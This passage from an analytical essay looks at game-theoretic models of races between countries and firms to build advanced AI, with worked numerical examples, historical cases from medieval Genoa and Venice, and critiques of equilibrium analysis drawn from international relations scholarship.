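Paying the laggard to stay out of the race, instead of sharing technology with it, creates a commitment problem. The gap keeps growing, and once it is large enough, racing may no longer be worthwhile for the laggard, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would resume racing while it still can. The leader foresees that too, and the deal can unravel from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by preserving the laggard's ability to retaliate. Stafford and Trager find that sharing succeeds and cash fails when everyday discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away.

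Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty's history supports the idea that the offer of access mattered, since countries without weapons demanded guarantees of it before they would accept the treaty. The effect on proliferation is harder to judge. Stafford and Trager acknowledge research linking civilian nuclear assistance to more attempts to acquire weapons, although one of the studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and the Goldilocks result relies partly on numerical calculations, so the exact gap matters less than the finding that the same two countries may be able to cooperate at one moment but not the next.

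### When to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat capability as growing continuously. Each of two firms advances its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is irreversible. While at least one firm continues, a disaster could permanently reduce both firms' profits to zero. The risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and doesn't fall as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

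A firm gains from continuing to develop its technology as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the rate at which disaster might strike. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium lies between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level as its own. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see that it has stopped and will want to stop too.

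In one of their examples, better technology enlarges the market and takes market share from the rival. With one set of values they use, the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 on the technology scale. If technology had no effect on market share, both limits would be about 1.0. Competition therefore takes the firms well past the point where they would otherwise stop, but not to certain disaster. A higher risk lowers both limits.

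This fairly hopeful result depends on quick detection. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long delay, stopping first means falling behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. In an example where continued development brings disaster after one unit of time on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds 15 units. The firms in that example can tolerate very slow detection because they value safety so much more than continuing.

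Doubt about whether the rival is rational changes this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. With an average detection delay of 3 units, stopping together immediately is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever. With a delay of 1, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a delay of 0.5, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Faster detection makes it less risky to stop first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. At some delays the second effect is stronger, so a verification system that improved gradually over a decade could make things worse before it made them better.

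Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms cannot restart, and they leave the problem of sustaining restraint over time to later work. This is a large omission for a moratorium lasting decades.

### Why the cost of disaster sometimes drops out

In Tan's model, the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect when players are ready to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the benefits. The leader gets (1 − S)πV − I minus the expected cost of disaster, and the follower gets SπV minus the same expected cost. That cost cancels when the two payoffs are set equal, so each player is ready to lead when V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π).

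Suppose that π = 0.9, I = 1, S = 0 and V = 5. If a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 10, the expected loss is 1, so the leader gets 2.5 and the follower gets −1. If a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 100, the leader gets −6.5 and the follower gets −10. The leader gets 3.5 more than the follower in both cases.

In Abraham and colleagues' race, by contrast, a large enough shared cost makes mutual caution an equilibrium. The results differ because Tan compares deploying only with letting the rival deploy, so somebody always creates the danger. Abraham and colleagues also consider a cautious rival. A country facing one can avoid the shared cost by being cautious too, so the cost affects its decision. If the rival accelerates, the cost cancels out, as in Tan's model.

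Suppose that, in the numerical example, the players could also agree that nobody deploys, and that this is worth 0 to each. When the loss from a disaster is 10, a player would still rather deploy and get 2.5. When the loss is 100, a player who trusts the rival to hold back would choose 0 over −6.5. The size of the disaster now affects the choice, and with the larger loss the game is a coordination game. Tan's result therefore shows only that fear of disaster can't restrain a player who is sure that the rival will deploy anyway. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about a race already under way because one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop, which ends the danger.

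The cancellation also requires each player to believe that its rival's AGI is as safe as its own. If a player believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%, a disaster that would lower its payoff by 100 adds 5 to the advantage of leading. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The players who worry most about disaster have the strongest reason to go first if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

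Whether a model really includes change depends on whether players' expectations about the future affect what they do now. In Tan's model, the value of AGI changes randomly over time, but the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan says the thresholds would be the same under a different random process, and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. So although the model is set in continuous time, its main result is closer to that of a fixed game solved at a single moment.

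### Twenty years of hard disk drives

The models of the AI race discussed so far have not been tested against a real race to AGI, because none has finished. Economists have had more success testing models of ordinary industries. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, estimated a dynamic game for the makers of hard disk drives between 1996 and 2016. About a dozen firms competed worldwide at the start, and only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remained at the end. If a large change in the set of players made equilibrium analysis useless, it should have been hard to apply to this industry.

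Igami and Uetake used data on prices, shipments, market shares, mergers and exits. They first estimated how demand responds to price, then inferred each firm's production costs from its market share, assuming that firms chose quantities to maximise profit. Those costs measured each firm's efficiency, which is part of the state. Finally, they looked for the costs of innovating, merging and entering that made the firms' observed decisions most likely. They had to solve the whole game again for each set of costs they tried, because a firm's decision to merge today depends on what it expects its rivals to do for years afterwards.

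Histories simulated from the estimated model show broadly the same decline in the number of firms as the real industry. Igami and Uetake also used the model to study policies that nobody had tried. They found that more competition encourages innovation up to a point, after which adding firms makes little difference. They concluded that the usual practice of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms are left strikes about the right balance.

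Their analysis relies on strong assumptions. Only one firm at a time can make a major decision, and chance determines whose turn it is. This makes the game much easier to solve, but real firms can act simultaneously. The analysis also assumes that firms correctly understand how the industry tends to evolve and that they pursue profit throughout the twenty years. The random influences on their decisions follow a distribution that the modeller chooses.

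The fit is encouraging, but a successful forecast would be stronger evidence. Igami and Uetake estimated the model from the same history it reproduces, and there is only one such history. They also knew which firms had mattered, what they made and what choices they had. An analyst in 1996 would have had to guess at much of this. The study shows that an equilibrium model can accommodate the disappearance of most of its players. It provides much less evidence about changes in what players want, because the goal of making money stayed the same.

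### What the players have to know

The main objection to stochastic games is that players must know the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. In the multi-period race, both countries know p. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly how the risk of disaster depends on the technology. In Stafford and Trager's model, neither country knows how much knowledge TAI requires, but they agree on the probability that the next frontier discovery will be enough. No government or company has this kind of information about AGI. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, what it will do and how dangerous it will be, and they have no earlier cases to calculate the odds from.

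Defenders reply that players can be uncertain about the probabilities and learn as they go. The modeller adds the players' beliefs to the state and updates them after each period. In the race with C − F = 0.2, suppose the countries think p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. They put the chance of no AGI in the first round at 70%, which is below the 75% needed for mutual caution, so they accelerate. If AGI doesn't arrive, the higher value of p becomes more plausible, and their estimate for the second round rises to about 76%, which makes mutual caution an equilibrium.

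This answers part of the objection. Players don't need to know the right probabilities, and a modeller can give them different beliefs and see whether they still cooperate. But they do need a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to, and learning can't add a state that nobody has imagined. Learning also takes experience. Disk drive makers saw prices, rival products and mergers year after year, and could correct their expectations. Countries racing towards AGI would learn from each round in which it failed to arrive, but they would see it arrive only once.

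Defenders can add that a fixed model also rests on a guess about the future, that nothing will change. That is a good reason to include changes people already expect, such as a moratorium with a start date or a rival that is catching up. For the more distant future, a stochastic game is more useful for finding which expectations would make an agreement fail than for calculating the chance of failure.

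## The view that equilibrium explains the short run and history the long run

Players in a stochastic game need to know a great deal about how the game might change. Avner Greif, an economist who studies medieval trade, and David Laitin, a political scientist, think this is more than real people can know. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004), they assume instead that people treat their circumstances as constant. An equilibrium of an ordinary repeated game can then explain why behaviour is stable over a few years. To explain why it breaks down after fifty, the analyst studies how the behaviour has changed the conditions that made it an equilibrium.

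### How an equilibrium can wear itself out

If everyone is playing a best reply, nobody has a reason to change what they do. It seems to follow that an equilibrium, such as a cartel or a peace between rivals, can end only because of some outside event. Political scientists had criticised game theory on this point, and Greif and Laitin consider the criticism basically fair.

Their answer is the quasi-parameter, a quantity that a modeller can treat as fixed when explaining behaviour today, even though that behaviour slowly changes it. A city's wealth, for example, is roughly fixed for anyone asking why its leading families keep the peace this year. After fifty years of peace and trade, the city may be much richer, which may weaken or strengthen the families' reasons for keeping the peace.

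An arrangement reinforces itself if these side effects widen the range of circumstances in which it is an equilibrium, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. It can reinforce itself even as it becomes less beneficial. Greif and Laitin give the example of state pensions, which help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. With fewer workers per pensioner, the scheme's returns fall, but pensioners become a larger share of voters, so political support for it rises.

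Behaviour can stay the same for a long time while the underlying conditions change. Most people can't observe those conditions directly, so they rely on what others do, which hasn't changed. Because attention is scarce, few people reconsider a habit that still works. Even those who notice the shift face a coordination problem, because a new way of behaving may benefit them only if others adopt it too. Pressure therefore builds gradually, and behaviour then changes suddenly, often in a crisis, once the old behaviour is no longer a best reply.

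### Genoa and Venice

For their main historical example, Greif and Laitin compare the two most successful trading cities of medieval Italy. In both, powerful clans agreed to govern together because they could earn more from overseas trade that way. From about 1096, elected consuls represented the main clans in Genoa. On their account, the peace depended on deterrence. Each of the two leading clans expected the other to seize the city if it could, and held back because the other was strong enough to resist.

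Cooperation made Genoa richer, which made it more tempting to seize. The clans prepared for that by buying and fortifying land, building networks of clients, and teaching their members to avenge insults to the clan.

In 1154 Emperor Frederick Barbarossa began trying to regain control of northern Italy. The threat kept Genoa's clans together for ten years, during which they acquired possessions overseas and turned the city towards long-distance trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The outside threat was now as low as it had been before 1154, when the city was at peace, but this time the clans went to war with each other, because there was more to win and they had spent years arming for the fight.

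In 1194 the emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, used promises and threats to get the clans to accept a new system. The city would hire an outsider, the podestà, for a year as its judge, administrator and military commander. He brought his own soldiers and received a large payment at the end of his term. A clan that had seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he had a strong incentive to oppose any clan that tried to seize it.

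The podestà restored the balance of power but gave the clans no reason to stop arming. They kept fortifying their homes and recruiting clients, and many families joined larger groups called alberghi under a shared surname. By the fifteenth century, about thirty alberghi dominated the city. Patronage and trade had also helped the popolo, the citizens outside the nobility, become a political faction. Eventually the podestà could no longer maintain the balance, and the system collapsed.

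Venetian clans had also fought for centuries over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. As Byzantine naval power declined in the eleventh century, peace at home became more profitable. The Venetians built a system in which every clan expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over. From 1032 they limited the Doge's power through councils. They chose a new Doge by drawing a committee of thirty by lot from the Great Council, then going through nine more rounds of lots and delegation. No family could have two members on a committee, and nobody could vote on a relative. There were many other posts, with short terms, so many clans got a turn in office and a share of the profits.

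A Venetian clan therefore had little use for fortresses or clients. Trade also made Venice richer, but the new wealth gave every clan there more to lose if the system fell. The same quasi-parameter, wealth, strengthened the peace in Venice and weakened it in the other city, depending on whether the clans expected to share it or fight over it.

The most persuasive evidence is the contrast within Genoa between the years before 1154 and after 1164, because the city and the level of outside threat were the same, though other things could have changed in that decade. The comparison with Venice is weaker. Greif and Laitin think Venice probably had less unequal clans at the start, a useful inheritance in the office of Doge, and a series of able leaders. Any of these might have helped keep the peace without the mechanism they describe.

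### Twenty-seven years of cooperation

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how behaviour can stay the same while the conditions that support it weaken. Suppose each player gets 3 a year from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the other gets −5, which is low enough to rule out taking turns at defecting. After any defection, neither player cooperates again.

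By the same calculation as for the yearly race between two countries, cooperation is an equilibrium if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ T − δ(T − 1), so the condition is

δ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1).

When T is 5, players need a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose theirs is 0.7, and each year of cooperation raises T by 0.1, much as trade raised the value of seizing Genoa. By the same condition, cooperation survives while T is at most 2.3 / 0.3, or about 7.67. If the players assume every year that T will stay where it is, they cooperate for 27 years, by which time T is 7.6. In year 28 it is 7.7, and both defect.

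The gap between the players' discount factor and the minimum needed for cooperation shrinks throughout the 27 years, but their behaviour stays the same and gives no warning. If a political crisis cut the discount factor to 0.65 in year 1, cooperation would survive, because the minimum is 0.5. In year 20, when T is 6.9 and the minimum is 0.66, the same crisis would end cooperation. This matches Greif and Laitin's reading of 1164, in which the loss of an outside threat destroyed a peace that had once survived without such a threat.

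In their own version of the game, the payoff from cooperation falls by a fixed amount each time the players cooperate, and the result is the same. When they let the payoff rise instead, the minimum discount factor falls every year, so an arrangement that survives its early years becomes safer. They note that Venice's system faced its hardest test early on.

During a moratorium on advanced AI, T could rise or fall. It would rise if chips and published research kept improving, because the lead a country could gain by breaking the moratorium would grow each year. It would fall if inspectors became better at catching violations.

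### When the players see it coming

The 27 years of cooperation depend on the players' ignorance. Suppose instead it is common knowledge that T will pass the threshold in year 28, meaning that both players know it, each knows the other knows, and so on. They will defect from year 28 on whatever has happened before, so neither has any future cooperation to protect in year 27. Against a cooperating opponent, defecting that year yields 7.6 instead of 3, and the payoff in every later year is 1 either way. Defecting is also better against a defector, so both defect in year 27.

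Both players can work this out in year 26, so they have no future cooperation to protect in that year either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to year 1, so they never cooperate. A known last round has the same effect, but this game has no last round, and in year 1 the temptation is only 5. If T were going to stay at 5, a discount factor of 0.7 would be comfortably high enough to sustain cooperation. Postponing the date by a thousand years would add steps to the argument without changing the result.

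Greif and Laitin prove the equivalent result for their own game. They add that when people know the date an institution will collapse, the analyst has to treat their dealings as a finite game.

Real people may not follow such a long chain of reasoning, just as most students did not name the lowest sum in the traveller's dilemma. People may also have better responses than defecting. Greif and Laitin argue that each Genoese clan cooperated only as long as the extra wealth was worth the extra danger, and that the clans later accepted the podestà to restore the balance. The numerical example allows neither response.

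If only one player knows that T will change, and the other still expects it to stay constant, the informed player does best to cooperate for 26 years and defect in year 27, one year before the other would have stopped anyway. Until then, it has an incentive to keep its knowledge private. Greif and Laitin also describe this pattern, in which an institution collapses once the informed side acts on what it knows.

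### When nobody knows the date

Cooperation can survive if the players know that it will probably end but not when. Keep T at 5, and suppose that after each year there is a probability h that both players move permanently to defection. To compare the options, count only what a player earns above the 1 a year from mutual defection. Cooperation adds 2 this year, and it continues into the next year with probability 1 − h. The total value of cooperating is therefore

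2 + 2δ(1 − h) + 2δ²(1 − h)² + … = 2 / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

Defecting adds 4 this year and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is an equilibrium if 2 / (1 − δ(1 − h)) is at least 4, so δ(1 − h) must be at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.7, h can be at most 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29.

At that limit, the players cooperate even though they expect cooperation to last only three and a half years on average. But if they were certain that it would collapse after a thousand years, they would never start cooperating.

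For other values of T, δ(1 − h) must be at least (T − 3) / (T − 1). The players become much less tolerant of risk as the temptation grows:

| T | Lowest discount factor if h = 0 | Highest h if the discount factor is 0.7 | Average duration of cooperation at that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 3.5 years |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 7 years |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.048 | 21 years |
| 7.5 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 91 years |

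The uncertainty has to be open-ended, though. If everyone is sure that cooperation will have ended by year 40, then year 39 is the last year it is possible, and backward induction starts from there. If everyone were convinced that AGI would arrive by 2040 and end the contest, this would have the same effect on an agreement to hold back, even if nobody knew the exact year.

Greif and Laitin's view therefore works only if change is slow, and if the players either don't foresee it or can't date it. If T jumped from 5 to 8 in two years, people would notice, and there would be hardly any stable behaviour for the equilibrium to explain. AI may be changing too fast for the view to apply. It is also hard to believe that the players don't foresee change in AI, since companies and governments openly plan for more capable systems. It seems more realistic to assume that they can't date it.

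### What the players know

In a full dynamic equilibrium, the players would foresee the rise in T and plan for it. Greif and Laitin accept that this sometimes happens, for instance when people design an institution to change in a set way once they learn how an uncertain event turned out. But they think it is unrealistic to assume that people generally have the information and can do the calculations this requires, and that repeated games are closer to how people see their situation.

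The choice between the two approaches can matter more than any of the numbers. In the example, players who treat T as constant cooperate for 27 years, while players who foresee its path never cooperate. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so to tell which prediction is right, an analyst would need evidence of what the players believed, such as meeting minutes or internal forecasts.

The calculation with an uncertain date falls between the approaches. It is a small stochastic game with two states, one in which cooperation is still possible and one in which it has ended. Markov perfect equilibrium would still rule out cooperation unless the state also included past defections.

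Greif and Laitin's approach also requires the analyst to see a drift that the players miss. That is reasonable for medieval Genoa, where historians know the outcome, but much less so for a contest still under way, where the analyst has no hindsight and the players can read the analysis. If someone worked out the date on which T would pass the threshold and publicly convinced both players of it, the players would stop cooperating at once if they reasoned as the model assumes.

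### Finding quasi-parameters in advance

Critics object that analysts can identify quasi-parameters only in hindsight. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, complain that Greif and Laitin do not show how to tell in advance which parameters an institution will alter. Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, call the idea ingenious because the same mechanism can explain both stability and change. But they describe quasi-parameters as "placeholders" for whatever side effects turn out to matter. They argue that the historical details are what really explain cases like Genoa, and that a reader could discard the formal models without losing much.

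The objection is largely right, but a model at least narrows what an analyst has to look for. In the repeated game, cooperation depends on the temptation payoff T, the discount factor, and the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the analyst can ask which of these cooperation itself is likely to change. The model also shows that cooperation becomes more fragile if T rises. It can't show that trade raised the temptation to seize control of Genoa but not of Venice. To learn that, the analyst has to know how each city shared its profits.

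Greif and Laitin concede part of this. They write that the line between parameters and quasi-parameters rests on observation, and that their models will keep a "tautological residue" until someone tests them on facts not used to build them. They propose one such test. If Venice's system weakened the clans and Genoa's strengthened them, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa. They do not report whether this happened.

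Their other pair of cases is closer to a forecast. They expected ethnic divisions to remain central to Nigerian politics, because groups that could show they were distinct gained states of their own and a share of oil revenue. In Estonia, they expected the divide between Estonians and Russian speakers to fade as young Russian speakers learned Estonian. They named the quasi-parameter, the country's ethnic make-up, before the outcome was known. A study of AI would have to do the same with its own quasi-parameters, and a wrong forecast would count against it.

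Mahoney and Thelen also doubt that institutions usually stay stable until they collapse. Britain's House of Lords lost powers in 1911, gained life peers in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000. None of these changes was a collapse, but together they turned a chamber of aristocrats into an occasional defender of civil liberties. On their account, change often happens because rules are ambiguous and people who dislike them find new ways to apply them. Aydinonat and Ylikoski point to a similar process in the European Union, studied by Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier. Member states write the treaties, but the EU's institutions bargain over what the treaties mean in practice, and this produces informal rules that influence the next treaty.

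Cooperation in the numerical example collapses suddenly partly because the players have only two options. If they could cooperate to different degrees, they might respond to a rising temptation by cutting back a little each year. An AI agreement could weaken in the same way, through increasingly loose readings of what counts as a dangerous system, long before anyone openly abandoned it.

The peace in Genoa began as a game between noble clans, and their rivalry helped to create a new player, the popolo. Greif and Laitin count the strength of the popolo as a quasi-parameter, along with clan identity and norms of revenge. But in a game between two clans, an analyst has no symbol for a faction that does not exist yet, and a better method for spotting quasi-parameters would not solve this further problem. The equilibrium can explain why the clans recruited clients and taught their sons to take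 revenge, but not what the popolo would want once it was strong enough to act for itself.

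## The view that players and preferences are what needs explaining

The popolo is one example of what some political scientists consider a general weakness. Modellers settle who the players are and what they want before looking for an equilibrium, but over several decades most of what needs explaining may be how those players and preferences came about. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, a critical review of mathematical work on international security, notes that each player's ranking of the outcomes must also be transitive, so a player that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

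Walt distinguishes two versions of the assumption that players are rational. "Thin" rationality means only that players pursue their goals sensibly, whatever those goals are. Few people would object to that, but it predicts nothing about a government until someone specifies the government's goals. "Thick" rationality adds a goal, such as power or wealth. The sceptics object to how modellers add it.

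### Where preferences come from

In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, responded to colleagues who used the prisoner's dilemma to explain how states cooperate without a world government. He credited them with important insights but objected that they took preferences as given. They didn't ask how often states really face a prisoner's dilemma, or how states' preferences form and change. They also concentrated on the choices states make and neglected how an issue comes to be posed.

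A general aim leaves many specific preferences open. Jervis points out that two rival states want to limit each other's influence, so each will oppose whichever faction the other supports in a third country. But we can't deduce from this which faction either state will favour. Similarly, a government that wants to stay ahead of China in AI could ban chip sales to Chinese companies to slow them down, or allow the sales to keep them dependent.

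Even the labels "cooperate" and "defect" can be hard to apply. In 1986 the United States was deciding whether to stay within the limits of a 1979 arms accord with the Soviet Union. One newspaper report that Jervis cites attributed continued American compliance to a delay by the Air Force. When the country exceeded the limits that November, some critics thought one motive was to show that the scandal over arms sales to Iran wouldn't stop the administration from acting decisively. In a payoff table, this would appear as cooperation followed by defection, although neither may have had much to do with the Soviet Union.

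Alexander Wendt went further and argued that states' dealings with each other shape what they are and what they want. Neorealists held that without a world government, states must look after their own security and therefore compete for power. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, replied that a state can't identify its enemies just from the lack of a world government. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, and British missiles worried the United States much less than Soviet ones did. On his account, states learned to treat each other as rivals from how they behaved towards each other, and they could learn to treat each other differently if that behaviour changed.

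The two-country race with c = 1 illustrates this. Suppose α, the weight each government gives to its rival's payoff, starts at 0.3, so that mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Then an incident starts a race, and each year of racing lowers α by 0.05. After two years α is 0.2, below the 0.23 that mutual caution requires, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who starts studying them at that point will see the dilemma and may wrongly conclude that they were always bound to race.

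A modeller can include this change by treating α as a quasi-parameter or as part of the state in a stochastic game. But if the players foresee the change, they have to decide which preferences to use in judging the future. A government with an α of 0.3 may dread its α falling to 0.2, even though it will not regret the change afterwards. Using the usual value function settles this question without justification, because it adds up payoffs from every period as if one unchanging player received them all.

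Wendt's approach also has to assume a starting point. An article on the website E-International Relations objects that he treats states as more or less blank slates before they first meet, although each brings images of itself and others from its own culture. His theory gives a reason to expect that racing will make governments more hostile, but it doesn't provide a rate of change, like the 0.05 in the example, for calculating how soon.

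### Is the United States one player?

In the race models, "the United States" has a single ranking of outcomes. Jervis mentions the debate over treating states as single actors only briefly because it was already familiar. Wendt makes the same simplification as the game theorists, treating states as if they were people with interests and fears. He does this partly because the field does and partly because he thinks the people who make up states turn them into something like persons.

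A government made up of several groups may have no consistent ranking of its options, even if each group does. Suppose three equally strong groups in Washington are choosing between a treaty with China, rules that bind only American companies, and an unrestricted race.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Race | Treaty | Domestic rules |
| Safety advocates | Treaty | Domestic rules | Race |
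| Opponents of treaties | Domestic rules | Race | Treaty |

Two of the three groups prefer the race to the treaty, two prefer the treaty to domestic rules, and two prefer domestic rules to the race. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which violates the transitivity requirement, so there is no "American preference" to put in a payoff table.

If the groups vote honestly on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between the treaty and domestic rules, the treaty wins and then loses to the race. If the first vote is between the race and domestic rules, domestic rules win and then lose to the treaty. An analyst who saw the United States race under one administration and sign a treaty under the next might infer that its aims had changed, even though only the agenda had changed. This illustrates Jervis's point about how issues come to be posed.

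Companies have similar divisions between founders, investors and staff, and their aims can also drift in the way Wendt describes. A company founded to develop AI cautiously might decide to race so as not to be left behind. It might then hire people who enjoy racing, take money from investors who expect a quick return, and get used to explaining why speed is responsible. Jervis cites psychological research suggesting that people often form their preferences from their own behaviour. If so, the company might keep racing after its original reason had gone.

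### The case for leaving this out

Game theorists had replies to much of this. Snidal (1985), in *The Game Theory of International Politics*, distinguishes using a game as a metaphor from using it as a model. A modeller has to state the assumptions and deduce conclusions consistent with them, and the results are sometimes unexpected. Modelling involves leaving things out, but Snidal adds that modellers shouldn't use the phrase "other things being equal" as an excuse to ignore what they omit, and should treat it as a reason to improve the model.

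Some of his colleagues claimed even less for their games. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Snidal's article, Oye (1985) said he used elementary game theory "in a purely instrumental fashion". Snidal makes concessions on two of the sceptics' points. He calls the problem of combining individual preferences into a "national interest" far from resolved, and he notes that the number of players isn't always given in advance. Countries setting up a trading bloc, for example, may choose its members according to how they expect each one to affect it.

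Robert Powell replies more directly in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), distinguishing preferences over outcomes from preferences over actions. A country may want the same outcomes for decades but change what it does because its expectations about its rival have changed.

In the two-country race with c = 2, a government should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to be cautious too. If its estimate falls from 85% to 75%, it will start racing. Newspapers may report that hawks have taken over, even though no payoff has changed.

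Powell suggests that Jervis and others conflated preferences over outcomes with preferences over actions because they concentrated on the prisoner's dilemma. When players face that game only once, a theory of which outcomes they prefer is also a theory of which action they prefer. The distinction matters only when a player's best choice depends on what the player expects others to do.

Changes in technology, like changes in expectations, can alter a government's payoffs without altering its underlying preferences. Suppose c is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by a harm of 20. If new evidence raises the probability from 5% to 10%, c rises from 1 to 2 and mutual caution becomes possible, although the government dislikes catastrophe as much as before. One of Jervis's own examples fits this pattern. American attitudes to antisatellite weapons shifted as satellites acquired offensive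 uses, but the underlying wish to protect the country need not have changed.

Another way to explain a country's preferences is to look at the groups within it. Ronald Rogowski, whose work Powell discusses, argued that foreign trade benefits whoever controls a country's most plentiful resource. In the late nineteenth century that was land in the United States and labour in Germany, so American farmers and German workers should have favoured open trade. If the balance of power between such groups shifts, a country's policy can reverse even though everyone in it wants the same things as before. Rogowski acknowledges that he has no theory of which group will win.

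The model can include elections in the same way. Suppose two countries play the c = 1 race every year with a discount factor of 0.9, and have agreed to be cautious. One of them holds an election every four years, and if the opposition wins, both countries accelerate permanently. The agreement is weakest in the last year before an election. Even then, judged by the present governments' payoffs, it holds if the opposition's chance of winning each election is below about 83%. Equilibrium analysis can therefore still be used when governments change every few years, if the analyst knows the parties and what each would do.

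Powell's distinction doesn't help when the deeper preferences change. If voters come to care more about future generations and the harm from catastrophe rises from 20 to 40, c also goes from 1 to 2, but no change in circumstances explains it. The same is true when racing makes governments more hostile, or when a company comes to value speed for its own sake. Powell concedes that an approach like Rogowski's does nothing to address the concerns of writers like Wendt. He also warns against taking his distinction too far, because an outcome in one game may be a choice of policy in a larger one.

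Rescuing the theory by assuming a still deeper preference is worth little unless the assumption predicts something else. Snidal mentions a well-known criticism of theorists who explained why people vote by saying that they get satisfaction from doing their duty as citizens. In the race, if a government becomes more cautious because evidence of danger has grown, other governments that accept the evidence should also become more cautious. If its values have changed, the shift is more likely to follow an election or a generational change, and to happen without new evidence. An analyst can check which pattern occurred, though both causes will often operate at once.

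### Developments nobody has thought of

So far, the analyst has been able to name what might change, but over decades a player may appear that nobody had imagined. Failing to think of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who had never thought of it might change their mind when a colleague mentions it, but someone who had considered it and ruled it out completely would not.

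In the mid-2000s the economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, and separately Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, developed ways to model players who are unaware of part of the game. The modeller writes down the full game and some smaller versions of it, each with some players or actions missing. At each point, every player believes that one of these versions is the actual game and chooses a best reply within it. A player who is aware of more than the others can also take their unawareness into account.

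Suppose a leading AI company is deciding whether to publish its methods. It expects a payoff of 6 from publishing, which would attract researchers, and 5 from secrecy. The company hasn't realized that a startup could use the published methods to build a competing system. Doing so would give the startup 2 and reduce the leader's payoff from publishing to 3. A rival company that sells computing power has realized this. It would get 4 if the startup became a customer and 2 otherwise.

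If the rival warns the leader, the leader keeps its methods secret and the rival gets 2, so the rival says nothing. The leader publishes, the startup enters and the leader gets 3. Each has made its best choice in the game as it understands it, and Halpern and Rêgo extend Nash equilibrium to cover such cases. In an ordinary game with the same payoffs, the leader would foresee the startup and choose secrecy.

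Merely mentioning the startup could change the result. If the leader then gave the startup a probability q of entering, it would publish only if 6(1 − q) + 3q is at least 5, which means that q is at most one third. The leader would have learned only that entry is possible, not how likely it is.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper doubt that equilibrium is the right concept once players discover new possibilities during the game. People who have just learned that a startup can enter have no experience of how startups behave, so their choices can't be a steady state. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper look instead for choices that a player could justify with reasonable beliefs about what the others will do, which usually rules out fewer outcomes than equilibrium does.

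These models can represent a player's ignorance and show why a better-informed rival might want to preserve it, but they can't represent the modeller's ignorance. The modeller had to think of the startup, give it payoffs of 2 and 0, and decide when the leader would find out about it. Evolutionary models assume much less about how players reason, but they also need a list of possible behaviours to start from.

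Halpern and Rêgo let players suspect that they are missing something. The leader could add an event called "something unforeseen" and guess that, if the company publishes, the event has a 20% chance of happening and would leave it with a payoff of 3. Publishing is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, so the company still publishes. At 40%, it would choose secrecy. This can justify general caution, but the guesses could come only from how often past surprises occurred and how bad they were. The company still wouldn't know whether to prepare for a startup, a foreign government or a leak.

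### Letting people play it out

Another option is to put people in the roles and let them improvise. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to very advanced AI. Three of these researchers ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions of any kind, divide up their research effort, and commit to both before seeing what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

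Most of the 43 games had between 8 and 12 participants, though some at conferences had up to 60. In at least 39, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected the facilitators' recollections in a structured exercise led by the fourth author, who had not run any of the games. The facilitators had filled in written reports for only 17 games, and much of the evidence therefore depends on memory.

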